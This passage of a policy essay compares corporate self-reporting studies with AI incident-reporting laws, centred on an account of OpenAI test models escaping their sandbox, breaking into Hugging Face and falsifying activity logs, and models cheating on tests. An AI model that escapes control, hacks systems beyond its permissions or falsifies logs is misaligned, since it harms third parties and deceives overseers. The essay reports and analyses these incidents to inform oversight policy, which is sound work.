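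In the model, the policy lowers C, the cost of reporting. A firm should also be more willing to confess after an inspection, because p then looks higher. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) supports this, finding that facilities under heavier regulatory scrutiny were more likely to confess.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led companies to confess. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 others, chosen at random from companies caught violating environmental law in the same period. The study concluded that regulators can do "relatively little" to encourage confessions, but that goes too far. Regulators had caught every company in the comparison group, so these companies had probably received more inspections than the average firm, and the comparison could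 easily miss an effect of inspections. The study does show that large companies confess more than small ones.

Firms seldom confess to serious violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared confessed violations with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The confessed violations were typically minor by comparison and more often concerned reporting failures. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore questioned the EPA's claim that its self-disclosure policy was a success. Confessed violations are minor partly because the policy excludes those that caused serious harm. But the model also predicts this pattern, since firms risk little by admitting to a missing form.

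A firm could confess to a trivial fault to look honest and attract fewer inspections. Toffel and Short found that regulators did reduce their scrutiny of firms that confessed, and they also tested whether the firms deserved it. In the 2008 working paper version of their study, they matched 688 facilities that confessed with over 19,000 that did not. Matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. Toffel and Short then followed the facilities for up to five years, counting inspections under the Clean Air Act and accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank. The table shows how the facilities that confessed changed relative to the others.

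| Facilities that confessed | Accidental releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | down 20% | down 17% |
| With a clean recent record | down 23% | down 23% |
| With recent violations | no significant change | no significant change |

The EPA and state inspectors mostly gave relief to the facilities that improved, though they had no firm policy or shared attitude toward confessions. The EPA did not promise fewer inspections. A former EPA lawyer told one of the researchers that the agency treated a confession as a "red flag". One inspector said a confession would make her less suspicious, and another said the opposite. If Toffel and Short had relied on interviews, they might have concluded that confessing was risky.

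Of the results in these studies, those for facilities with clean records best support the idea that reporting can start a cycle of cooperation. They also fit the signalling theory that Toffel and Short use, in which a gesture shows good faith only if it would be too damaging for a bad firm to fake. Admitting a violation is riskier than signing a voluntary code of conduct. Most earlier studies of such codes and similar programmes found little measurable improvement, and a review cited by Toffel and Short found that participants in voluntary environmental programmes did no better than non-participants.

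But the facilities chose whether to confess. A facility that had just hired a better environmental manager might both confess and have fewer accidents, and matching on past inspections would not rule this out. Facilities also report their own accidental releases, so one that expected fewer inspections might have become careless about reporting them. The difference in releases between facilities with clean and bad records was only marginally significant. The published version of Toffel and Short's paper, from 2011, reports that firms that confessed improved both their compliance and their environmental performance.

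### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The mine study tests what happens when information reaches a new audience. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, have had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, but the law put them in front of investors.

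Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared mines whose owners had to disclose safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. The first group had 151 SEC-registered owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. At their mines, safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Productivity also fell.

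An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems*, reports that a company's value fell by 0.39% on average when it disclosed that an inspector had issued an imminent danger order. Owners might have cared about a loss of that size, which is $7.8 million for a company worth $2 billion.

Mine operators report their own injuries, so some of the fall in reported injuries could be concealment. But citations, which federal inspectors write, fell by a similar proportion. The drop in productivity also points to a real change, because making a tunnel safe would slow down the work and hiding an injury would not.

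The comparison is weaker than random assignment because SEC-registered owners tend to be larger and attract more attention. Congress passed the law three months after an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a mine owned by the listed company Massey Energy. Other listed owners may have improved safety because of the disaster rather than the law.

The results support the view that publication can improve conduct, but they don't contradict the model's prediction that it can discourage firms from reporting violations. An owner cannot suppress a citation that an inspector has already written, so publishing it deters violations without discouraging honesty. Publishing violations that firms report themselves deters both violations and honest reporting. The study does not measure how owners and inspectors got along afterwards, and fewer citations could mean safer mines without any more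 trust.

### When firms report too much

American banks have an incentive to report too much about possible money laundering, whereas the concern so far has been that firms report too little. Banks must file a confidential report with the Treasury Department when a transaction looks suspicious. The government can fine them heavily for failing to file, but it seldom punishes them for reporting an innocent customer.

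*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) showed how large fines can make banks' reports of suspicious transactions less useful. Suppose a report costs a bank $200 in staff time, and the fine for failing to report a launderer is $20 million. In the model, the bank then reports any transaction with more than a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a fine if unreported. If the fine rises to $100 million, the threshold falls to one in 500,000, and the bank will report almost anything unusual.

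The investigators then have too much to read. Suppose they can follow up 1,000 reports a year. If the banks file 1,000 reports, 200 of which concern real launderers, the investigators look at all 200. Suppose instead that higher fines lead the banks to file 10,000 reports, 300 of which concern launderers. If the investigators cannot tell which ones those are, they will look at only about 30 of them, and so find fewer launderers even though the banks have reported more.

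A bank that reports transactions without judging whether they are suspicious is gaming the rule, even if every report is accurate. It meets the letter of the rule and looks vigilant, but leaves the government to decide what is suspicious. This is easiest where the reporting threshold is vague, as "suspicious" is, and an operator whose rule specifies a number of grams of missing material has much less room to do it.

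Takáts argued that American data fit the theory because, as fines rose, banks filed more reports while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This evidence is weaker than that of the other three studies because it rests on national trends, with no comparison group of banks whose fines stayed the same. The United States also rewrote its money-laundering rules and gave investigators other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and either change could have affected the number of reports or prosecutions.

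Like the model, Takáts's theory predicts that higher fines produce more reports. But the model treats every report as equally useful, and the theory corrects that. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report, which would raise C. That would be a bad idea for accidents that firms might otherwise hide, but it makes sense for reports that cost too little to send.

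## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the rules on reporting AI incidents

The first American laws on AI incidents may produce almost no reports, because they require one only after very serious events, whereas money-laundering investigators get more reports than they can read. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California's reporting law was already in force, but a state official said the break-in was not serious enough to require a report. OpenAI published an account anyway, and governments in the United States and Europe responded with demands, investigations and proposals for stricter rules.

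### What developers must report, and to whom

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September with Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

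The report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports through the same confidential portal, which Cal OES describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The state's public records law does not cover the reports. From 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and legislature an annual summary that names no companies.

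New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition of an incident but shorten the deadline to 72 hours. In New York the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A developer in California could more easily delay reporting by putting off deciding that what it has found is an incident. A developer that fails to report in New York risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The act does not let private parties sue.

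| Law | In force | Deadline | What triggers a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | critical safety incident |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | critical safety incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | start of 2027 | 72 hours | critical safety incident |
| EU AI Act | enforceable since 2 August 2026 | "without undue delay" | serious incident |

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the European Commission's AI Office. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for the largest developers is far more than New York's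 maximum.

### The four categories

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
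3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it unless someone was hurt. The legislature wrote in the same act that timely reports would keep officials informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", but officials would learn of an AI system killing 50 people without a confidential report.

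The high threshold was a political compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required outside audits. Wiener's second attempt became SB 53, which a California Assembly analysis described as "very light-touch". Wiener has since said that SB 1047 would have covered the July incident, though as its author and a candidate for Congress, he had an interest in saying so.

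### How the break-in became public

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had detected and stopped the intrusion without outside help. The company said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

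On 21 July, OpenAI said its models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. The models, at least one of them unreleased, had escaped during an internal test of their hacking ability, for which the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards. The day before, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's account of the breach.

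OpenAI also voluntarily gave outside investigators an unusual amount of access, but it set the limits on what they could study. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published their findings in late August. Mission Local reported that the two groups could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated the incident and fixed the problem.

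### Applying California's test

The break-in did not fit any of the three categories that require harm, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) therefore applies the category on deception, which has three elements.

For the statute to apply, the models first had to have deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and one could read the event as software using every available means to finish its task. METR's investigation later found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which is close to what the statute describes.

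The deception also had to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack in a controlled setting. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not designed the test to see whether the models would deceive it or attack a real company, so this element is probably met.

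Finally, the deception had to show materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control, and the models did both. But the law also requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena thought this element would be the hardest to satisfy, because the break-in did little damage and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk a little.

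All three elements must hold at once, so moderate doubts about each add up. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a court would find deception, an 80% chance that it would place the event outside the evaluation, and a 25% chance that it would find materially increased risk. If the three judgements are independent, the chance that the company had to report is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 16%

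Under New York's law, the expected penalty for a first failure to report would then be at most $160,000 (16% of $1 million), even if the company were certain to be found out. That is a negligible amount for a company with billions in revenue.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". METR had not yet published its finding about the logs. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reading of the law, but the timing exposes a flaw in it. The best evidence of deception came more than a month after OpenAI disclosed the incident, from an investigation the law did not require. A developer that has 15 days to decide whether to report an incident will often not know by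 then whether its model deceived it.

### Applying the EU's test

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, concluded that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful. In *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), they point out that the act's definition of a reportable incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and that the break-in arguably caused none of these. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding.

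It is also unclear how far the act covers models still in testing. It exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether this exemption covers a model that escapes from a closed test into the real world. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, according to DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology firms. But OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible. If only that model had escaped, the case for a duty to report would have been weaker, even if the harm to Hugging Face had been the same.

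OpenAI had reason to report even if it was unsure whether it had to. The EU's code of practice for these models, which OpenAI signed in 2025, states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that this clause makes reporting less risky for a company that is unsure of its duty.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether a company uses that freedom. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the site only for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious allegations. The Commission told Euractiv that it had received no formal report of this incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). Euractiv inferred that OpenAI was reading "serious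 incident" narrowly.

Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI filed an incident report on another case, in which its agents took over a German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and Hennis both reported in September that the Commission had confirmed a filing. Euractiv reported that there was none. Incident reports are confidential, so only OpenAI and the Commission can settle the question.

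### What the disclosure brought

Within two weeks of OpenAI's account, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve all material about the intrusion and said it "may have violated State and federal law", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They also wanted OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the break-in until it could show the testing was safe, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had released.

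California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had not signed the letter, announced an investigation. Members of Congress demanded records, mostly without success. In Europe, the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

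The attorneys general relied on consumer-protection and privacy laws. Criminal hacking law is a poor fit because prosecutors must prove that someone intended the unauthorised access, and no one at OpenAI appears to have told the models to attack Hugging Face.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed the request but found OpenAI's professed support for SB 53 "a little funny".

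OpenAI may have wanted to burden its rivals. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the costs could create a "moat" around established firms, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. That advantage would be small under the present law, which exempts companies that train smaller models, but it would grow if legislators lowered the computing threshold.

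Newsom went further than OpenAI had asked. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, make independent oversight mandatory and let the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). They still need legislation to take effect.

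### Was OpenAI punished for its candour?

OpenAI volunteered information and then faced a threatening letter from 15 states, an investigation in California and questions from Brussels. Other developers could conclude that silence is safer. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

But OpenAI's role would probably have come out anyway. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, gone to law enforcement and kept records of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. OpenAI had to expect that investigators would trace the attack back to it, and being identified by them would have been much worse than admitting its role. Its admission that its models were responsible is therefore weak evidence of good faith.

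The details are better evidence of candour. OpenAI disclosed that it had switched off safeguards for the test and explained why the models broke in, neither of which Hugging Face could have found out from its own records. The attorneys general complained that the model had operated "without adequate safeguards", so they probably used the company's own account against it. They were objecting to the break-in, and nothing suggests that they would have been gentler if OpenAI had hidden it. Still, a developer deciding how much to publish will notice that only OpenAI could have supplied the most damaging details.

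Companies' behaviour in other incidents helps to separate the two readings. If they disclose out of candour, they should be about as prompt when nobody is looking. Fischer and Presta, Mission Local, Hennis and Euractiv describe several cases:

| Incident | How it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | the victim announced it, then OpenAI explained it | 5 days after the victim's notice |
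| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Reuters reported it | leadership had known for weeks |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems | independent researchers reported it | about 4 months after the event |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI emailed a public government inbox | a month after discovery |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies in an outside lab's test | Google confirmed it when The Wall Street Journal asked | nearly 2 months |

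OpenAI disclosed fastest when the victim had already called the police, as the simple model of when firms report predicts, because the chance of discovery was highest in that case. But the sample is tiny and includes only incidents that came to light. The Hugging Face break-in was also the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, so the company may have treated it as more urgent. Anthropic and Meta fit the pattern less well, since they disclosed their incidents within days of OpenAI's account, though by then every developer had reason to fear that someone else would find its incidents first.

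OpenAI disclosed more despite the hostile response. In September it published further cases of models taking unexpected actions and an internal framework for faster reporting. It apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Pressure from governments may have made it more forthcoming, but reporters and outside researchers were also exposing its incidents at the time.

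### Where to set the threshold

Nearly everyone who has written about the incident wants a lower reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, as well as events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or show that a safeguard failed. Zaheed Kara's GovAI brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

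A low reporting threshold can also fail. AI agents often do unexpected things, and METR found in an earlier study that models "routinely" tried to cheat on its hardest tests. If a developer ran a million agent sessions a month and its agents did something unexpected in one in a thousand, a rule covering every unexpected act would produce 1,000 reports a month from that developer alone. If the law also heavily punished failures to report, developers would report everything, as American banks did with suspicious transactions.

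A better rule would require a prompt report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer system. The developer would not have to decide whether the model meant to deceive it or how much catastrophic risk had increased. The rule would cover Hugging Face, the Australian portal and the companies that Gemini hacked. OpenAI's own proposal is similar, but it also requires the conduct to compromise confidential information, so it would probably not have covered the German wiki, where nothing was stolen.

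Companies could report lesser events in a periodic summary, which Arnold and Llerena suggest they could anonymise and aggregate. The EU's code of practice already has the beginnings of two tiers, because it requires reports only of serious incidents but also tells developers to consider near misses when they reassess their risks.

California probably needs new legislation to make any such change. Newsom's office said SB 53 was "designed to be updated", but the annual review the law requires covers only which models and developers count as frontier, not which incidents developers must report. New York's new office can impose further reporting requirements by regulation.

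Until the reporting threshold is lowered, California will learn almost nothing from a lack of incident reports under SB 53. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The first annual summary might show no incidents, and readers could not tell whether developers had been careful, had hidden something, or had incidents that fell below the threshold, which almost none reach.

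### Confidentiality and follow-up

Confidentiality should encourage honest reports, but if SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI had done only what the law required, the public would have learned much less than it did. The state would have received a short statement and later mentioned the event in an anonymous summary. Even Hugging Face might not have learned who attacked it, because the law lets officials share reports with certain government bodies but does not require anyone to tell the victim. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such attacks.

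A duty to notify the victim quickly would meet much of that demand without making every incident public. The victim needs the information most urgently and can judge whether to publish it. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to be able to warn other companies that might be vulnerable, and to share reports with federal agencies and allied countries, which are better equipped than a state emergency office to assess them.

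Reporting rules need separate deadlines for a first notice and a full report. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first, if a full report would interfere with containing the incident, and a thorough account once the incident is over. OpenAI's apology to Australia supports separate deadlines because it concerned the choice between telling a victim early and finishing an investigation first.

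The thorough account will often leave out what officials most want to know. SB 53 allows a developer to amend its report but does not require this. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the July incident that a short summary would not answer, such as how secure the test environment was, whether there had been earlier warnings and how quickly OpenAI told those affected. METR and Redwood could not pursue several of these questions because of the limits they had accepted. The AI Office can, and its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are the first real test of whether legal powers get more information from developers than an invitation does. Kara also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and rules on what data developers must keep. Without those rules, an investigator with full legal powers might find that the logs are gone.

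Kara and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* both favour safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. The record of the EPA's Audit Policy, a precedent, suggests that firms would use a safe harbour mostly for minor faults. A further obstacle in the United States is that no federal law clearly requires AI developers to report such incidents, and a state can promise leniency only on its own behalf. California could not have stopped Iowa's attorney general from using OpenAI's account of the incident. A safe harbour limited to the report itself would also let prosecutors use evidence from the victim. This is reasonable, because the aim is to reduce the legal risk of honest reporting without excusing the break-in.

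California's November recommendations would let the state order a model shut down after an incident report. Officials may well need that power in an emergency, but it gives developers a strong new reason to decide that an event falls just below the reporting threshold, because they could lose their most valuable product by reporting it. The same recommendations would require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. If the outside testers are competent and can tell the state what they find, they would make it harder to hide an incident and so offset some of the temptation not to report. If the legislature adopts the shutdown power without the testing, it should expect fewer reports of the incidents it most needs to hear about.

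## Reports on AI capabilities and safety plans

The state laws that require developers to report incidents also make the largest developers describe in advance the dangers of their models and how they will manage those dangers. Most of this appears on public websites, so anyone can compare what a company promised with what it did.

### What the largest developers must disclose

California and New York put the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a law firm's note, explains that New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with California's SB 53. The two laws now require much the same documents:

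| Document | Who sees it | Main contents | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan (a "frontier AI framework") | everyone | which abilities the developer considers dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights | reviewed yearly; changes explained within 30 days |
| Transparency report | everyone | intended uses and restrictions, results of risk assessments, role of outside evaluators | by the release of each new model |
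| Internal-use summary | state officials | assessments of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | normally every three months |

A developer chooses the safeguards in its safety plan, but it must comply with them and may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years.

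The internal-use summaries cover what outsiders can least observe, since developers use models internally before releasing them and may never release some. Developers in California can set a different schedule for filing the summaries if it is reasonable and they notify Cal OES in writing, while those in New York need the regulator's agreement. California's statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the summaries from public records requests and restricts them to officials with a specific need to know. Cal OES's annual report will cover only incidents, so the public may never learn whether developers filed any summaries.

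*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while officials verify their claims. So far the state has relied more on trust than on verification. ECHA can order a chemical firm to fill a gap in its registration dossier, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no similar power over a thin safety plan. The report recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models.

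One contributor to the report now works at Cal OES, another at Anthropic and a third at OpenAI. Such moves bring expertise to a state emergency office that badly needs it, but they can also lead to regulatory capture.

### The EU code and the White House Accord

In Europe, developers disclose more to the regulator than to the public. The *Safety and Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers of the most advanced models one way to comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Developers who follow it give the AI Office their safety plan, and a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

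That lets a company write more frankly, but outsiders cannot hold it to a plan they have never seen.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on companies' own boards. President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, signed it with the heads of six companies on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document calls for four layers of checks at each company:

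1. controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and after release
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
4. an independent committee of the board that receives all these reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

No report from these layers goes to the government or the public, and the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The accord is therefore not mandated disclosure, but it may be a step toward it, since the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

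In December the companies agreed on dates. Each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

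The accord also does not define who may be an auditor or how independent they must be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the examples of a firm that reviews controls it helped to design and a firm that agrees to leave major risks out of an audit's scope. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the objection is sound. An auditor who examines only a developer's defences against biological misuse can truthfully report that they work, and a director may take that as approval of the whole safety programme. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded "AI Assurance Levels", which would standardise what an audit can conclude, and says that somebody credible must oversee the auditors.

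### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety plan, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, soon accused OpenAI of breaking that plan and thereby violating SB 53, which had been in force for less than six weeks.

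OpenAI's safety plan calls for special safeguards on models with High cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's response that it needed them only when High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI admitted that the plan's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had sought to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

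A company that can wait until a promise applies to clarify it can resolve any ambiguity in its own favour. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have fixed the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI's case also depends on how autonomous its model is. The company said it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

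In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, but it applied High-level safeguards anyway. It had no definitive evidence about autonomy either, yet it concluded that it did not need the extra safeguards there. This inconsistency is the most persuasive part of the case against the company.

But OpenAI also got into trouble partly because it had been cautious. If it had classified the model below High when in doubt about cybersecurity, the question of extra safeguards would never have come up. Another developer could learn from this to classify its next model lower.

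The complaint relied on two documents OpenAI had published. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: a developer adopts a plan of its choice, changes it when necessary, and doesn't violate it or lie about it. A breach could cost the company millions of dollars. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

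The risk of such complaints gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose a plan contains ten specific promises, and each has a 5% chance of going wrong in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that the company breaks at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With only three promises, it is about 14%. A company can also keep all ten promises but word them so loosely that nobody can show a breach. This gaming would be almost impossible to punish, because the law lets developers write their own standards.

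### Did the July models reach the highest level?

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July raised a more serious question about the same plan. The version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level. At the level above, called Critical, it requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. This difference matters because at least one of the July models was unreleased, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test.

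A model can count as Critical in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out novel attacks on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. The July models arguably qualified, since nobody appears to have told them to attack Hugging Face. But Hugging Face stopped them without help, and one successful break-in does not show that the models could defeat many well-defended systems.

The plan leaves this decision to OpenAI, which has a strong reason to decide that the models fell short of Critical. Classifying them as Critical would in effect admit that it had been developing them without safeguards its own plan required, and SB 53 has made such a breach illegal. The question is at least as hard as the one about autonomy in February, and OpenAI has much more to lose from the answer.

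### Lawsuits against compelled disclosure

The Midas Project used a company's published statements to hold it to its promises, but other disputes began because a company did not want to publish. Elon Musk's companies brought two of the most important lawsuits of this kind in California, so these cases may reflect one owner's readiness to sue as much as the industry's attitude.

Musk's social network, X, challenged AB 587, a 2022 state law. It required large platforms to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined six categories of content, such as hate speech and disinformation. A district judge refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (2024).

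What counts as hate speech is a matter of opinion, and the US Constitution's First Amendment limits the government's power to make anyone state an opinion. The Ninth Circuit therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a rule closely tailored to it. California's law, AB 587, failed the second requirement. According to *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, the court suggested that the state could have asked whether a company was moderating certain kinds of speech without making it define them.

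California and X Corp. settled in February 2025. In the agreement, quoted in California Insider's *California and X Corp. Reach Settlement in First Amendment Dispute*, they asked the court to declare that the disputed provisions violate the First Amendment. The less contentious parts of the law remain in effect, according to AEI, a Washington think tank.

The second lawsuit challenges an AI law directly. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is and whether it includes personal information. Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training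 Data Law* (2025). The day after suing, xAI published a brief summary of its training data, which it said gave away no secrets.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land (2026) describes how Bernal dealt with each of xAI's arguments:

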